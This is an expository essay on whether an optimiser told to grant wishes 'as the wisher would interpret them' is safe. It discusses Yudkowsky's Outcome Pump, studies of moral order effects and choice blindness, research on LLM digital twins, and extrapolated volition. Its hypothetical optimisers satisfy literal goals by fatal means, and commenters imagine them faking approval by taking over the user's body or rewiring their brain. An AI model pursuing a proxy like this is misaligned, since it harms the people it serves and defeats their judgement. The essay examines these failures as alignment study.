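# Asking an optimiser to interpret a wish as the wisher would

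## Wishes, optimisers and the clause about interpretation

An optimiser is a system that searches many possible actions or outcomes and brings about the one that scores highest on its goal. The principal is the person the optimiser should act for, also called the wisher when the request is a wish. Problems arise when the optimiser's goal differs from what the principal wanted. A wider search makes the difference matter more, because it reaches outcomes the principal never thought to rule out. One proposed remedy is to add an instruction to interpret each request as the person who made it would. Whether that works depends on what "as the person would" means.

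Requests between people rarely need such an instruction. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan give an everyday example in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026). If you ask a friend for coffee, the friend will pour a cup or buy one, and will not hand you a bag of raw beans or snatch a stranger's drink, although your request excluded neither. They take a second example from a 1987 book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, is told that there is, cannot find it, and learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is literally true, but the person who asked presumably wanted a drink. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that nobody can list every caveat in advance, and that people manage because a competent listener knows enough of the context to guess well, or knows to ask.

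A reading here is a rule that assigns a goal to each request. Raw coffee beans would satisfy the goal that the literal reading assigns to "get me coffee", but not the goal assigned by the intended reading, the one the principal meant, so far as there is one. Two readings differ if they assign different goals to at least one request, so they can agree on every request made so far and still differ. The interpretive clause is the added instruction to grant requests as the wisher would interpret them.

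Stories about magic that grants wishes literally are much older than any optimiser. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener took them as warnings about machines. He retold W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener wrote that people who start a machine they cannot stop in time "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really desire. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, another 2026 essay, Schneier and Raghavan add the stories of King Midas and of Tithonus, who gained immortality without youth.

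### The Outcome Pump

When a wish goes wrong in a story, the reader can blame the genie's malice. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) ruled out that explanation by replacing the genie with a mindless device. This device, the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user connects it to a coin, specifies heads and tosses the coin, the user will see heads.

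The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. Yudkowsky's name for this assignment is the future function. If heads carries a 99% chance of a reset and tails a 1% chance, a fair coin comes up tails at odds of 99 to 1. The arithmetic behind the example is simple:

new probability of an outcome ∝ ordinary probability × (1 − reset probability)

For tails the product is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and for heads it is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. A user who wants as much of something as possible makes the reset probability fall as the amount rises. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that spits out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The chance of escaping a reset is ten times greater for $100, so the Pump multiplies the odds of $100 over $10 by ten. The user doesn't need to know the largest attainable sum. If a request is improbable enough, however, the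 device breaks down before the outcome arrives.

In the story, your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot go in after her. The Pump does not accept instructions in English, but it has scanners and pattern matching. You hold up a photograph of her head and shoulders, and the device finds the rest of her body by contiguity. You then make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far enough from the centre to make a reset very unlikely.

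The table illustrates the selection step. Its distances and exact plans are invented, but the explosion and the fall come from Yudkowsky's story.

| Plan | Distance from the centre | Her condition afterwards | Rank before the patch | Rank after "do not explode the building" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gas main explodes | 150 m | Dead | 1 (wins) | Excluded |
| She falls from a window and rolls down a bank | 25 m | Dead | 2 | 1 (wins) |
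| A firefighter walks her to the pavement | 20 m | Alive and unhurt | 3 | 2 |
| She stays in her room | 5 m | Dead | 4 | 3 |

Her condition is the only column that matters to you, and it plays no part in either ranking. (The table treats the four plans as equally likely at the outset. The real Pump would also favour whatever was likelier to happen anyway, as the formula shows.)

Yudkowsky argues that the wish sounded safe because people do not even consider plans to which they assign extreme negative values. A human rescuer would never think of blowing up the building, and so neither does the person making the request. He compares this to the mistake of some early biologists, who held that selection between groups for small populations would lead individuals to restrain their breeding. When experimenters enforced such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of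 immature females. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves.

The Pump also has a safeguard, the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to any outcome in which the user presses it. In the story, the user has barely started to reach for the button when a flaming beam falls on them. The penalty applies only if the button is pressed, and a dead user can't press it. The safeguard therefore removes futures in which an unhappy user can still act, but leaves those in which the user is content or unable to press the button.

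### Why patches multiply

The obvious repair, forbidding what went wrong, can lead to another bad outcome. In Yudkowsky's version, you give a reset probability of about 1 to any outcome that spreads the building's materials over too large a volume, and your mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. In the table above, one more patch, against falls, would be enough to put the firefighter on top, but only because the table has four rows.

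The real list has a row for every physically possible course of events. A plan is dangerous if the principal would reject it and it scores higher than the best plan the principal would accept. A set of patches works only if it rules out every dangerous plan. Otherwise the optimiser selects the highest-scoring dangerous plan that remains. Giving the optimiser more power adds rows at the top of the list. Yudkowsky's examples are a nuclear weapon, which would move your mother further from the building than an exploding gas main could, then flinging her body out of the Solar System, and then things that no human would think of. Patches that work for a weak optimiser can therefore fail for a stronger one with the same goal.

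Yudkowsky parodies the result in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, an attempt to write wishes without loopholes. The parody rules out exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to take out the body. He compares this to programming a computer to add by entering one sum after another. Your brain does not store a statement that blowing up a building with your mother in it is a bad idea. You judge it bad because you foresee that she would die and you do not want her to. Someone who writes down such judgements one by one, without whatever produces them, creates a lookup table that needs an entry for every path through time.

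A reader of *AIs as Modern Genies* objected that Midas could easily have avoided his fate by wishing that only the rocks he touched would turn to gold. The objection has some merit, because a restriction of that kind protects everything except the few things it names, whereas a patch protects only the one thing it names. But the restriction helps only when the wisher can say in advance which few things may change, and a rescue from a fire can involve almost anything in the neighbourhood.

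You could also ask for the right thing more directly by putting your mother's survival, rather than her distance, into the future function. Yudkowsky shows how much that leaves out. You value her health and state of mind as well as her life, so a rescue by a giant purple monster is worse than a rescue by a fireman but much better than no rescue. A wormhole that drops her on a desert island saves her life but cuts her off from everyone she knows. You would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her, but Yudkowsky also asks about the life of a convicted murderer and the loss of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G Minor. He grants that the full set of such judgements has a finite Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a shortest complete description of it exists, but that description can still be very long. He concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality",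 and in a note of May 2024 he insisted that this is a claim about the complexity of human values and not about what a machine could understand.

This reasoning underlies Yudkowsky's division of genies into three kinds: those a wisher can safely ask to "do what I should wish for", those for which no wish is safe, however the wisher words it, and those with little power or intelligence. The Outcome Pump is of the second kind. On his account, a genie is safe only if it shares all the wisher's criteria of judgement, and the wisher then has no need to make a wish.

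Two comments under the essay challenge that claim. One argues that it is too strict, because there must be far more nearly safe genies than perfectly safe ones, which makes the nearly safe ones the sensible target. The other doubts that sharing every criterion would be enough. People have so far chosen from a narrow range of options, within which food that tasted good also tended to be healthy. That changed when manufacturers widened the range of foods. A genie with your exact criteria would choose from a far wider range still, and its choices might lack the benefits that used to come with yours. The rescue story shows that an optimiser with only a few of the wisher's criteria can produce results that are terrible by the others, and that adding the missing criteria by hand is slow, but it doesn't settle either objection.

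### Making the wisher the judge

If writing down the criteria is hopeless, the wisher might instead judge the outcome directly. Several commenters proposed ways to do this with the Pump. One suggested reversing the Regret Button, so that it counts as pressed unless a satisfied user switches it off with a long password. The same commenter admitted that this would also accept a future in which your brain has spontaneously rewired itself to hate your mother, but judged that much less likely than a proper rescue. Another suggested requiring your future self, identified by DNA and bodily continuity, to write "ABRACADABRA" and a statement of approval on a piece of paper. Someone replied, "Genie takes over your body." A third proposed that the genie choose any path that ends with the user saying thank you without coercion, and someone answered that defining coercion is itself an exhaustive problem.

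All of these proposals substitute a physical event for approval. The password and the note are easier to specify than approval, just as distance was easier to specify than rescue, but an optimiser may find ways to produce the event without the approval. How much this matters depends on which way of producing the event is easiest. The commenter who suggested the password may be right that a Pump of modest power is more likely to produce an honest rescue, since rewiring a brain is a very improbable accident. That defence weakens as the optimiser gains its own means of causing such things.

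Another comment asked for a genie that understands a programming language, so that the wisher could instruct it without ambiguity. The Pump's goal, distance from the centre of a building, was already about as exact as a goal can be, and the device did only what the future function described. The error was in the choice of goal, which a more exact language would not have corrected.

### The exchange of March 2011

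In March 2011, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay named DevilMaster proposed a different addition, the interpretive clause: "I wish that wishes would be granted as the wisher would interpret them".

The clause about interpretation has an advantage over patches. Yudkowsky's argument about length applies to a wish that describes the wisher's values. The clause only refers to the wisher, who already has those values, and a reference can be very short even when the thing it refers to is enormous, as a library's shelf mark is shorter than the book. Unlike "do what I should wish for", the clause keeps the request and affects only how the optimiser interprets it.

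The clause works only if the optimiser can work out what the wisher meant. The Outcome Pump could not, because it takes no English and contains nothing about people beyond the shape of one body. The clause needs an optimiser with a human model, that is, assumptions about how a person's words and actions depend on what the person wants. Between people, a very similar phrase works well. *Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses* (2024), a commentary on deliberate misunderstanding, describes a parent who asks "can you do your homework?" and adds "you know what I mean", to head off the answer "yes, I can". Extra caveats would only give a determined child more loopholes, whereas the appeal to common ground closes them. The commentary says the same phrase would not help with a machine that optimises a fixed numerical score. It works on the child because the child already understands the request and is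 only pretending not to, whereas the machine has no such understanding to appeal to.

DevilMaster's proposal drew two short replies. A commenter named FAWS made two objections. The first is that the clause does not protect against unforeseen consequences. Granting a wish may mean affecting things the wisher does not understand, in which case the wisher may have no interpretation for the optimiser to follow.

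FAWS's other objection is that the clause may be underspecified, meaning it allows more than one reading and nothing in the request or the wisher's mind decides between them. The optimiser could consult an imagined version of the wisher who understands the matter, but there might be several such versions, and they might disagree.

In the remaining reply, a commenter named pengvado wrote that the clause does not protect against "a reflectively-consistent misinterpretation" of its own wording. A property is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it would choose to keep it after examining it. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill and so refuses a pill that would make him want to. Pengvado applied the idea to the optimiser's understanding of the words "as the wisher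 would interpret them", which the optimiser has to interpret before it can obey them. If it misinterprets them, and using that misinterpretation to interpret the clause again leads to the same result, its own check will find nothing to correct.

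## Cases the wisher has never considered

FAWS's objection about unforeseen consequences covers two situations. In the first, the wisher has a definite reading of the request but doesn't foresee what it leads to. In the second, the wisher has no reading of the case until someone asks, and the answer may then depend on how and when they ask. An optimiser that knew everything in the wisher's mind could still fail in either situation. In the first, it might carry out the wisher's reading with results the wisher hates, and in the second, it would find no reading to carry out.

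### A clear reading with an unforeseen result

Suppose a gardener wishes for every slug in her garden to disappear for good. She means exactly that, and would say so if asked. She also loves to watch the hedgehogs that visit at night, and does not know that they come for the slugs. The optimiser removes the slugs and the hedgehogs stop coming. Instructing it to prefer the intended reading of her wish over the literal one makes no difference, because both readings give the same goal and neither supplies the fact she was missing.

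An optimiser that knows the fact could tell the gardener before acting, or work out what she would say if she knew it. Either would probably save the hedgehogs, but neither is interpretation in the ordinary sense. The second option replaces the actual wisher with an idealised one, a better-informed version of her whose verdict counts as the answer.

This problem, among others, came up in a later comment thread under Yudkowsky's essay. The thread began with a proposal very close to DevilMaster's, "I wish for you to interpret my wishes how I interpret them", and a challenge to find anything wrong with it. One commenter replied that people already fulfil each other's requests in unwelcome ways. The commenter added that a genie better at divining your intent would also be better at finding ways to fulfil your wishes that you might not want, and that it is not obvious this process would end well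 if taken to its limit.

That reply conflates understanding with reach. An optimiser that understood the gardener better would know that she is fond of hedgehogs, which would make the accident less likely. But greater reach would make it more likely, because the optimiser could then change more things that she has never connected with slugs. Whether a stronger optimiser is safer under the clause depends on how much of its strength is understanding.

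### Readings that form only when someone asks

Other replies in the thread doubted that there was any interpretation for the genie to follow. One commenter wrote that a person often has a dozen conflicting impulses and may interpret a wish differently depending on last night's sleep or on lunch. Another argued that your answers to questions about your intent may depend on the order of the questions and on what you happen to have studied, and that large parts of your interpretation may not exist until someone asks you about a hypothetical case. This commenter concluded that, given a sufficiently powerful genie, no real entity corresponds to "how I interpret the wish".

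A powerful genie may have to settle questions that the wisher has never considered, which a friend fetching coffee rarely does. To grant you a very long life, it has to decide whether a life counts as yours if your body is replaced part by part, or if a copy with all your memories carries on after you die. Your answer may depend on which case you consider first. If someone asks you about an artificial hip, then a heart, then a small piece of the brain, you might agree at each step and end by accepting the copy. If they begin with a copy that wakes up while you are still alive, you might refuse to call it you, and then become suspicious of gradual replacement as well. You would be answering honestly in both conversations, and neither would distort your earlier view, because you didn't have one. An optimiser that consults you, or a model of you, therefore has to choose where to begin, and the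 instruction "as I interpret it" doesn't specify a starting point.

Even if you could answer every such question, the genie would still have to know your answers without asking. The commenter argued that wishing for such a genie amounts to wishing for it "to do all the work of being you", because it would need a model of you exact enough to give your answers to questions you have never thought about and would find hard.

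DevilMaster's wording refers to how the wisher *would* interpret a wish, which seems to avoid the problem that the wisher may not have an answer yet. One commenter in the later thread asked for a definition of "would". Another replied that most aspects of a wish have an implicit interpretation based on the wisher's values. You may never have considered whether a wish for long life should turn you into a fungal colony, but you would have said no if anyone had asked. On this view, a disposition to answer can stand in for an answer. The philosopher Saul Kripke, however, argued that dispositions cannot settle what a person means. The fungal colony is a convincing example because you would say no however anyone put the question, whereas your answer about the copy of your memories may depend on how the question is put.

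### Near-ties and large changes

The best reply in the thread accepts that the wisher has no settled answer to some questions, but argues that this matters little. Suppose you ask for a long life and the genie must choose between 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% chance. Your preference may depend on your mood or on the wording of the question, so the genie may well get it wrong, but you would be only slightly displeased if it did. You would strongly object to being turned into a fungal colony, and that preference is easy to predict. The genie is therefore likely to make mistakes mainly where you care little about the outcome.

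Simple arithmetic shows when this works. Suppose you care only about how long you live and whether you die in pain, and a painful death is as bad for you as losing D years of life. Then a life of L years with probability p of a painful death is worth L − pD. The table gives this value for both options from the comment and for a third, invented option, at three values of D.

| D (years) | 200 years, 20% risk | 201 years, 21% risk | 400 years, 80% risk |
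|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 190 | 190.5 | 360 |
| 100 | 180 | 180 | 320 |
| 600 | 80 | 75 | −80 |

The commenter's two options are equally good at D = 100. At any other value, choosing the worse one loses you 0.01 × |D − 100| years, which is half a year at D = 50 and five years at D = 600. So the genie can be badly mistaken about how you feel about pain and still do you little harm.

The third option is better than the first by 170 years at D = 50 and worse by 160 at D = 600. Suppose you have no settled value of D, and would give a low figure after a good holiday and a high one after visiting a dying relative. Your choice between 200 and 400 years is then as hard to predict as your choice between 200 and 201, but a wrong prediction matters much more. The reply from the thread assumes that a preference is hard to predict because the options are nearly equal, but it can also be hard to predict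 because the wisher has never decided how much something matters.

Philosophers use the small-improvement argument to distinguish being nearly indifferent between two options from being unable to choose between them. If you are nearly indifferent, a modest bonus on either option should decide the matter. For example, five more years would settle the choice between living 200 years and living 201. But if you cannot choose between 200 years in your own body and a thousand as a copy, adding five years to one option will probably leave you just as undecided. The genie therefore cannot infer from your indecision that you would hardly mind either outcome.

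A defender of the reply could still recommend caution. The first option in the table is worth having at all three values of D, so a genie that avoided any option with a disastrous value at some plausible D would never choose the third. This rule seems sensible, but the interpretive clause does not contain it. It is an extra instruction for cases where the wisher's interpretation gives no answer.

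Whether terrible readings are easy to rule out also depends on how they are described. Anyone would refuse to become a fungal colony, but fewer people might refuse "a stable form of biological survival, without pain or fear", which could describe the same outcome. An optimiser that tests plans against a model of the wisher has to describe each plan, and the description can leave out what the wisher would have objected to.

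Anna Salamon's 2007 comment, the source of the comparison with manufactured food, raises a further difficulty that applies even when the wisher answers firmly. If human judgement is a reliable guide to value only among the options people normally face, a wisher might approve, whatever the wording, of contentment without the friendships, health and satisfying work that usually accompany it. But if value is simply what the wisher approves of, a firm approval can't be mistaken, so Salamon's point holds only if a person can approve of something and be wrong about it, perhaps because they would change their mind after living with the result.

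### Order and wording

Psychologists have measured how far moral judgements depend on the order and wording of questions. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) compared professional philosophers with two other groups and found order effects of similar size in all three, even though philosophers discuss such cases for a living. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later work has confirmed the effects in philosophers.

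The same two researchers then tried to eliminate the effect. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants read versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In Switch, a person diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, a person shoves a hiker into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

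Of the participants who saw Switch first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. Since the order was random, it must have decided the answer for at least 21 people in every 100. Half the participants were told to reflect and to imagine other versions of each case, with a compulsory 15-second delay. They took about twice as long to answer, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the order effect, or that familiarity with the problem, expertise in it, or a stable prior opinion did. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the corresponding figures were 26% and 56%, though that group was small and its difference from other philosophers was not statistically significant.

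The individual ratings give the near-indifference reply some support, because the firmer judgement changed less with the order of the cases. The average rating for Push, which most people think is wrong, moved only from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. The average for Switch moved from 3.2 to 4.2, crossing the midpoint of the scale, which stands for neither good nor bad. But whether Switch is permissible is not a trivial question, since six lives depend on the answer.

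Wording had a larger effect than order. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 of 800 people and one that had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody, or faced a parallel choice about a nuclear accident. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the text described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when the text described how many would die, so the wording decided the answer for at least 47 in every 100.

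The near-indifference reply may apply here too, because both programmes save 200 people on average. The psychologist David Mandel defended the answers differently, suggesting that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the two wordings describe different choices. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answered that each wording should then have had the same effect whether it came first or second, but answers to the second scenario moved closer to an even split. They also expected experts to know that the numbers were exact, but left open that some other explanation might make the pattern rational.

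An order effect on general principles would be the most troubling result for an optimiser, because the optimiser would apply those principles to cases that nobody had asked about. In the 2012 study, order affected how many philosophers accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, with 62% accepting it in one order and 46% in the other. The doctrine holds that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. The larger study did not reproduce this difference, as 59% accepted the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The evidence that order changes verdicts on particular cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes the principles people draw from them.

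### Defending a choice one did not make

A wisher's answers may be unreliable, and experiments on choice blindness suggest that the wisher may also fail to notice when an optimiser gets one wrong. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked participants to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly gave some of them the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, a later study, recounts that participants missed the swap in most such trials and explained why they had chosen that face. Their explanations did not differ significantly in certainty, detail or emotion from those that people gave for their real choices.

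Attractive faces may be another near-tie, but members of the same group also swapped samples of food, and participants detected no more than half of the swaps even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) extended the method to moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, and a magic trick reversed some of their answers on the page. Most reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one of two. Many of them argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just written.

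These results weaken the evidence an optimiser might draw from the wisher's later defence of a result. A wisher who gives good reasons for a result based on a mistaken reading might have defended the opposite result just as well. The results do not prove that the participants had no opinion to begin with, because someone who sees an answer marked on their own survey has good reason to trust that answer over their memory.

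### Predicting one person's answers

The commenter who spoke of "the work of being you" asked how a genie could know your answers without asking you. Researchers now try something similar with language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. They give a model information about one person and ask it to answer as that person would, a simulation often called a digital twin.

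Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults from interviews of about two hours each. They originally reported 85% accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the simulations were 85% as accurate as participants were at repeating their own answers two weeks later, which does not mean that 85% of the answers matched. Simulations given only demographic information reached about 70% on the same scale.

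A later and harder test gave poorer results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions, then put both the people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between the simulated answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 0.748. Simulations with only demographic information scored 0.746, a model with no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The average correlation between the twins' answers and their humans' answers, which measures how well the twins captured differences between people, was about 0.20. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better.

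Park and colleagues have since rerun their analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model. Given both the interview and survey answers, it matched 72.8% of participants' answers to the General Social Survey, while participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everyone matched 59.3%, so the model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and participants' own consistency. In five economic games played for real money, however, the extra information brought no improvement, and no simulation predicted a person's choices better than the average choice did. People's answers about themselves helped predict their other answers, but not their choices when money was at stake.

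Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, suggest why similar methods can produce such different scores. Much of the accuracy in this field comes from predicting the average answer to each question, which requires no knowledge of the individual. In all four datasets they examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone scored higher than the language model did. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concludes that a low average error on personality tests is not evidence that a model has captured the individual.

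Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how each person's answers differed from the average. In one dataset, the same people had answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, so the researchers could separate lasting differences from noise.

| Part of a person's difference from the average answer | Share of the variation | How much the language model recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people | 6.4% | About a third |
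| Lasting views on particular questions | 54.8% | About a tenth |
| Noise, which changed between the two occasions | 38.8% | None, since it is unpredictable |

For questions like these, it is too strong to claim that a person has no interpretation until someone asks. About 61% of the differences between people persisted a month later, and most of these lasting differences concerned particular questions. A person's own earlier answers recovered 58% of those lasting views, nearly six times as much as the language model did, so the information exists even where the model misses it. The model did much better on questions about support for policies than on other questions, perhaps because people's recorded politics were more informative about those.

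This kind of stability is weaker than it looks, however, because the participants answered the same questions both times. Someone whose answer depends on the wording can still give the same answer when the wording is repeated. A philosopher who gambles whenever a question is worded in terms of deaths, and plays safe whenever it is worded in terms of lives saved, would look consistent in a test that repeated only one version. Repeating a question also doesn't help with a case the wisher has never considered, because the optimiser has no earlier answer to use.

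## Which version of the wisher decides

If an optimiser has no earlier answer from the wisher, it can ask for one. But a wisher who has never heard of the matter needs an explanation first, and the explanation changes the wisher. Different explanations may lead to different answers, which is how FAWS's imagined wishers could come to disagree.

The optimiser could teach the actual wisher instead of imagining a better-informed one. The main difference is that an actual wisher can refuse to be taught. In both cases, the optimiser has to decide what to teach, in what order and when to stop.

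### Six levels of understanding

Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* sets out six levels, from an optimiser that has no information about what people intend to one that does what an idealised version of the wisher would decide. It uses the example of an instruction to cure cancer at the first, second and fourth levels. In the table, the examples for the other three levels and the failures after the first row were invented for this report.

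| Level | What the optimiser must know | What it does when you tell it to cure a cancer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No understanding of intentions | Only the task | Removes the tumour by whichever plan scores best | The plan kills the patient, unless you notice and veto it |
| 2. Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Which things people generally care about, such as health | Seals the blood vessels it cuts, though you never mentioned them | It ruins something it has no record of people caring about, such as a singer's voice |
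| 3. Do What You Know I Understood | What you expect to happen | Tells you that the patient will lose some hearing, which you did not expect | You had no expectation either way, so it finds no mismatch to report |
| 4. Do What I Know I Mean | How your behaviour reflects your preferences | Works out that you want the patient to be healthier, and not merely free of a tumour | You are wrong about a fact, and it faithfully carries out your mistake |
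| 5. Do What I Don't Know I Mean | Which further facts might change your mind | Warns you that this tumour grows so slowly that treatment would do more harm | It wrongly predicts what would change your mind |
| 6. Extrapolated volition | What you would say if you were as intelligent as the optimiser | Follows that verdict, perhaps leaving the tumour alone for reasons beyond you | Several improved versions of you give different verdicts |

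An optimiser that takes the interpretive clause in its plainest sense works at the fourth level, because it looks for what the wisher means now. The gardener who lost her hedgehogs needed one at the fifth level. At that level, Arbital recommends that the optimiser warn the wisher rather than act on its prediction of what the wisher would have said, unless there is strong reason to trust its model. If different versions of the wisher would react differently to a fact, an optimiser at the fifth level can still tell the wisher the fact and let them decide, but one at the sixth level has to pick a version.

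Using higher levels of understanding brings other risks. The user may stop checking the optimiser's guesses. If it guesses correctly 99% of the time, people may become careless, and one failure in a hundred requests is still frequent enough to be disastrous. Arbital contrasts this with a success rate of 99.999999%, or one failure in a hundred million. Consulting the user about an idealised verdict may also harm the user. In Arbital's example, the optimiser reports that a far more intelligent version of the user would want them to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, because it might change their mind about some things, and asks whether they would like to check that argument. A user who checks it by looking may no longer have the same standards afterwards. The danger may be smaller if the optimiser uses its higher levels of understanding only to flag problems in plans that a simpler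 process has produced.

### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) worked out the idea behind the sixth level as a goal for a very powerful AI. He began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but there is also a sense in which he wants box B, which Yudkowsky calls his "volition".

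A helper who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B or quietly move the diamond into box A. The helper could also destroy box A with a flamethrower, or let Fred make his own mistake so that he chooses boxes more carefully in future. Handing him box A would not help him much. The case is easy because the Fred who knows one more fact is almost the same as the Fred who asked. People say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that they are describing what an imagined, better-informed Fred would choose.

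Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer from islands where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, and asks him the harder question of what the code of a safe one should look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Freds whose lives took different courses would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them. FAWS raised the same problem of disagreeing versions seven years later. Even so, today's Fred has some wishes that bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips.

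Besides changing what a person knows, extrapolation can give them more time and ability to think, more experience of living with others, and a character closer to the one they would like to have. In another example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. An examination of his mind shows that the real cause is hatred, although Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Few people would object to that verdict, but the optimiser reaches it by removing a feeling, which is a larger intervention than telling Fred about a box. It gives Fred's ideals priority over his hatred because Fred would do so himself.

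Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far such a result can be trusted, and called them ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, as when you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when you would not want the banana once you had it but would complain if you did not get it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At a short distance you would readily agree with it, at a medium one you would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long one you would find it incomprehensible.

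When there is too much spread and muddle, the system leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down. Distance weakens instructions to do something much faster than it weakens warnings. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

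### The same two facts in opposite orders

Two well-informed versions of the same person can disagree. In an invented case, Ruth's late husband left an unfinished novel, and she asks an optimiser to do with the manuscript whatever she would want. She has not read it and doesn't know that it contains a loving portrait of their daughter, who died young. She also doesn't know that in his last month her husband told a friend he wanted it burnt.

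Ruth ends up knowing about both the portrait and her husband's remark, but her response depends on which she learns about first. If she learns about the portrait first, she imagines giving copies to her daughter's friends, and then dismisses the remark as the low mood of a dying man. If she hears about the remark first, she resolves to honour it, and then thinks of the portrait as something he had a right to keep private.

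Suppose the portrait counts 5 points towards keeping the manuscript and the remark counts 4 towards burning it. Once Ruth is leaning one way, however, she gives only half weight to anything that favours the other.

| How Ruth learns the facts | After the first fact | After the second fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait, then remark | +5 | 5 − 2 = +3 | Keep it |
| Remark, then portrait | −4 | −4 + 2.5 = −1.5 | Burn it |
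| Either order, full weight to both | +5 or −4 | 5 − 4 = +1 | Keep it |

An optimiser that chooses the order of the lessons therefore determines the verdict. A similar effect may explain why the philosophers judged two trolley cases differently depending on which came first.

The last row suggests that the optimiser could treat Ruth's half weighting as a bias, remove it, and report that she would keep the manuscript. But loyalty is partly a matter of giving less weight to reasons for breaking faith. A Ruth who has resolved to honour her husband's last request might reply that giving those reasons half weight is what it means to have resolved something. The Ruth who wants copies for her daughter's friends would happily call it a bias, since correcting it supports her. Although neither version is missing any facts, they disagree about whether to correct the weighting as well as what to do with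 the manuscript.

### Whether one informed self exists

Ruth had to learn only two facts, but some philosophers have defined a person's good as what that person would want with full information about all the lives open to them. David Sobel and Connie Rosati objected that perhaps no single person could have all that information.

Sobel's difficulty is that the informed self must know what each of two lives is like to live in order to compare them fairly, and a description may not be enough. Living them one after the other does not work either. A woman who has spent twenty years as a touring musician cannot then discover what it is like to be a nun who entered the convent at seventeen and never wanted to be anywhere else. Someone could wipe her memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end, but whoever then compared the lives would do so with one particular temperament. Rosati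 argued that what a person can appreciate depends on traits of this kind. A timid judge and a reckless one could take in different things from the same memories.

Rosati also asked why the informed self should have any authority. If becoming informed has changed my character, my informed self's wishes may matter to me no more than a stranger's. One fix is to ask what she would want for me as I am, rather than for herself. She would then not buy me a season of opera tickets that only she could enjoy, but her advice would still depend on her values.

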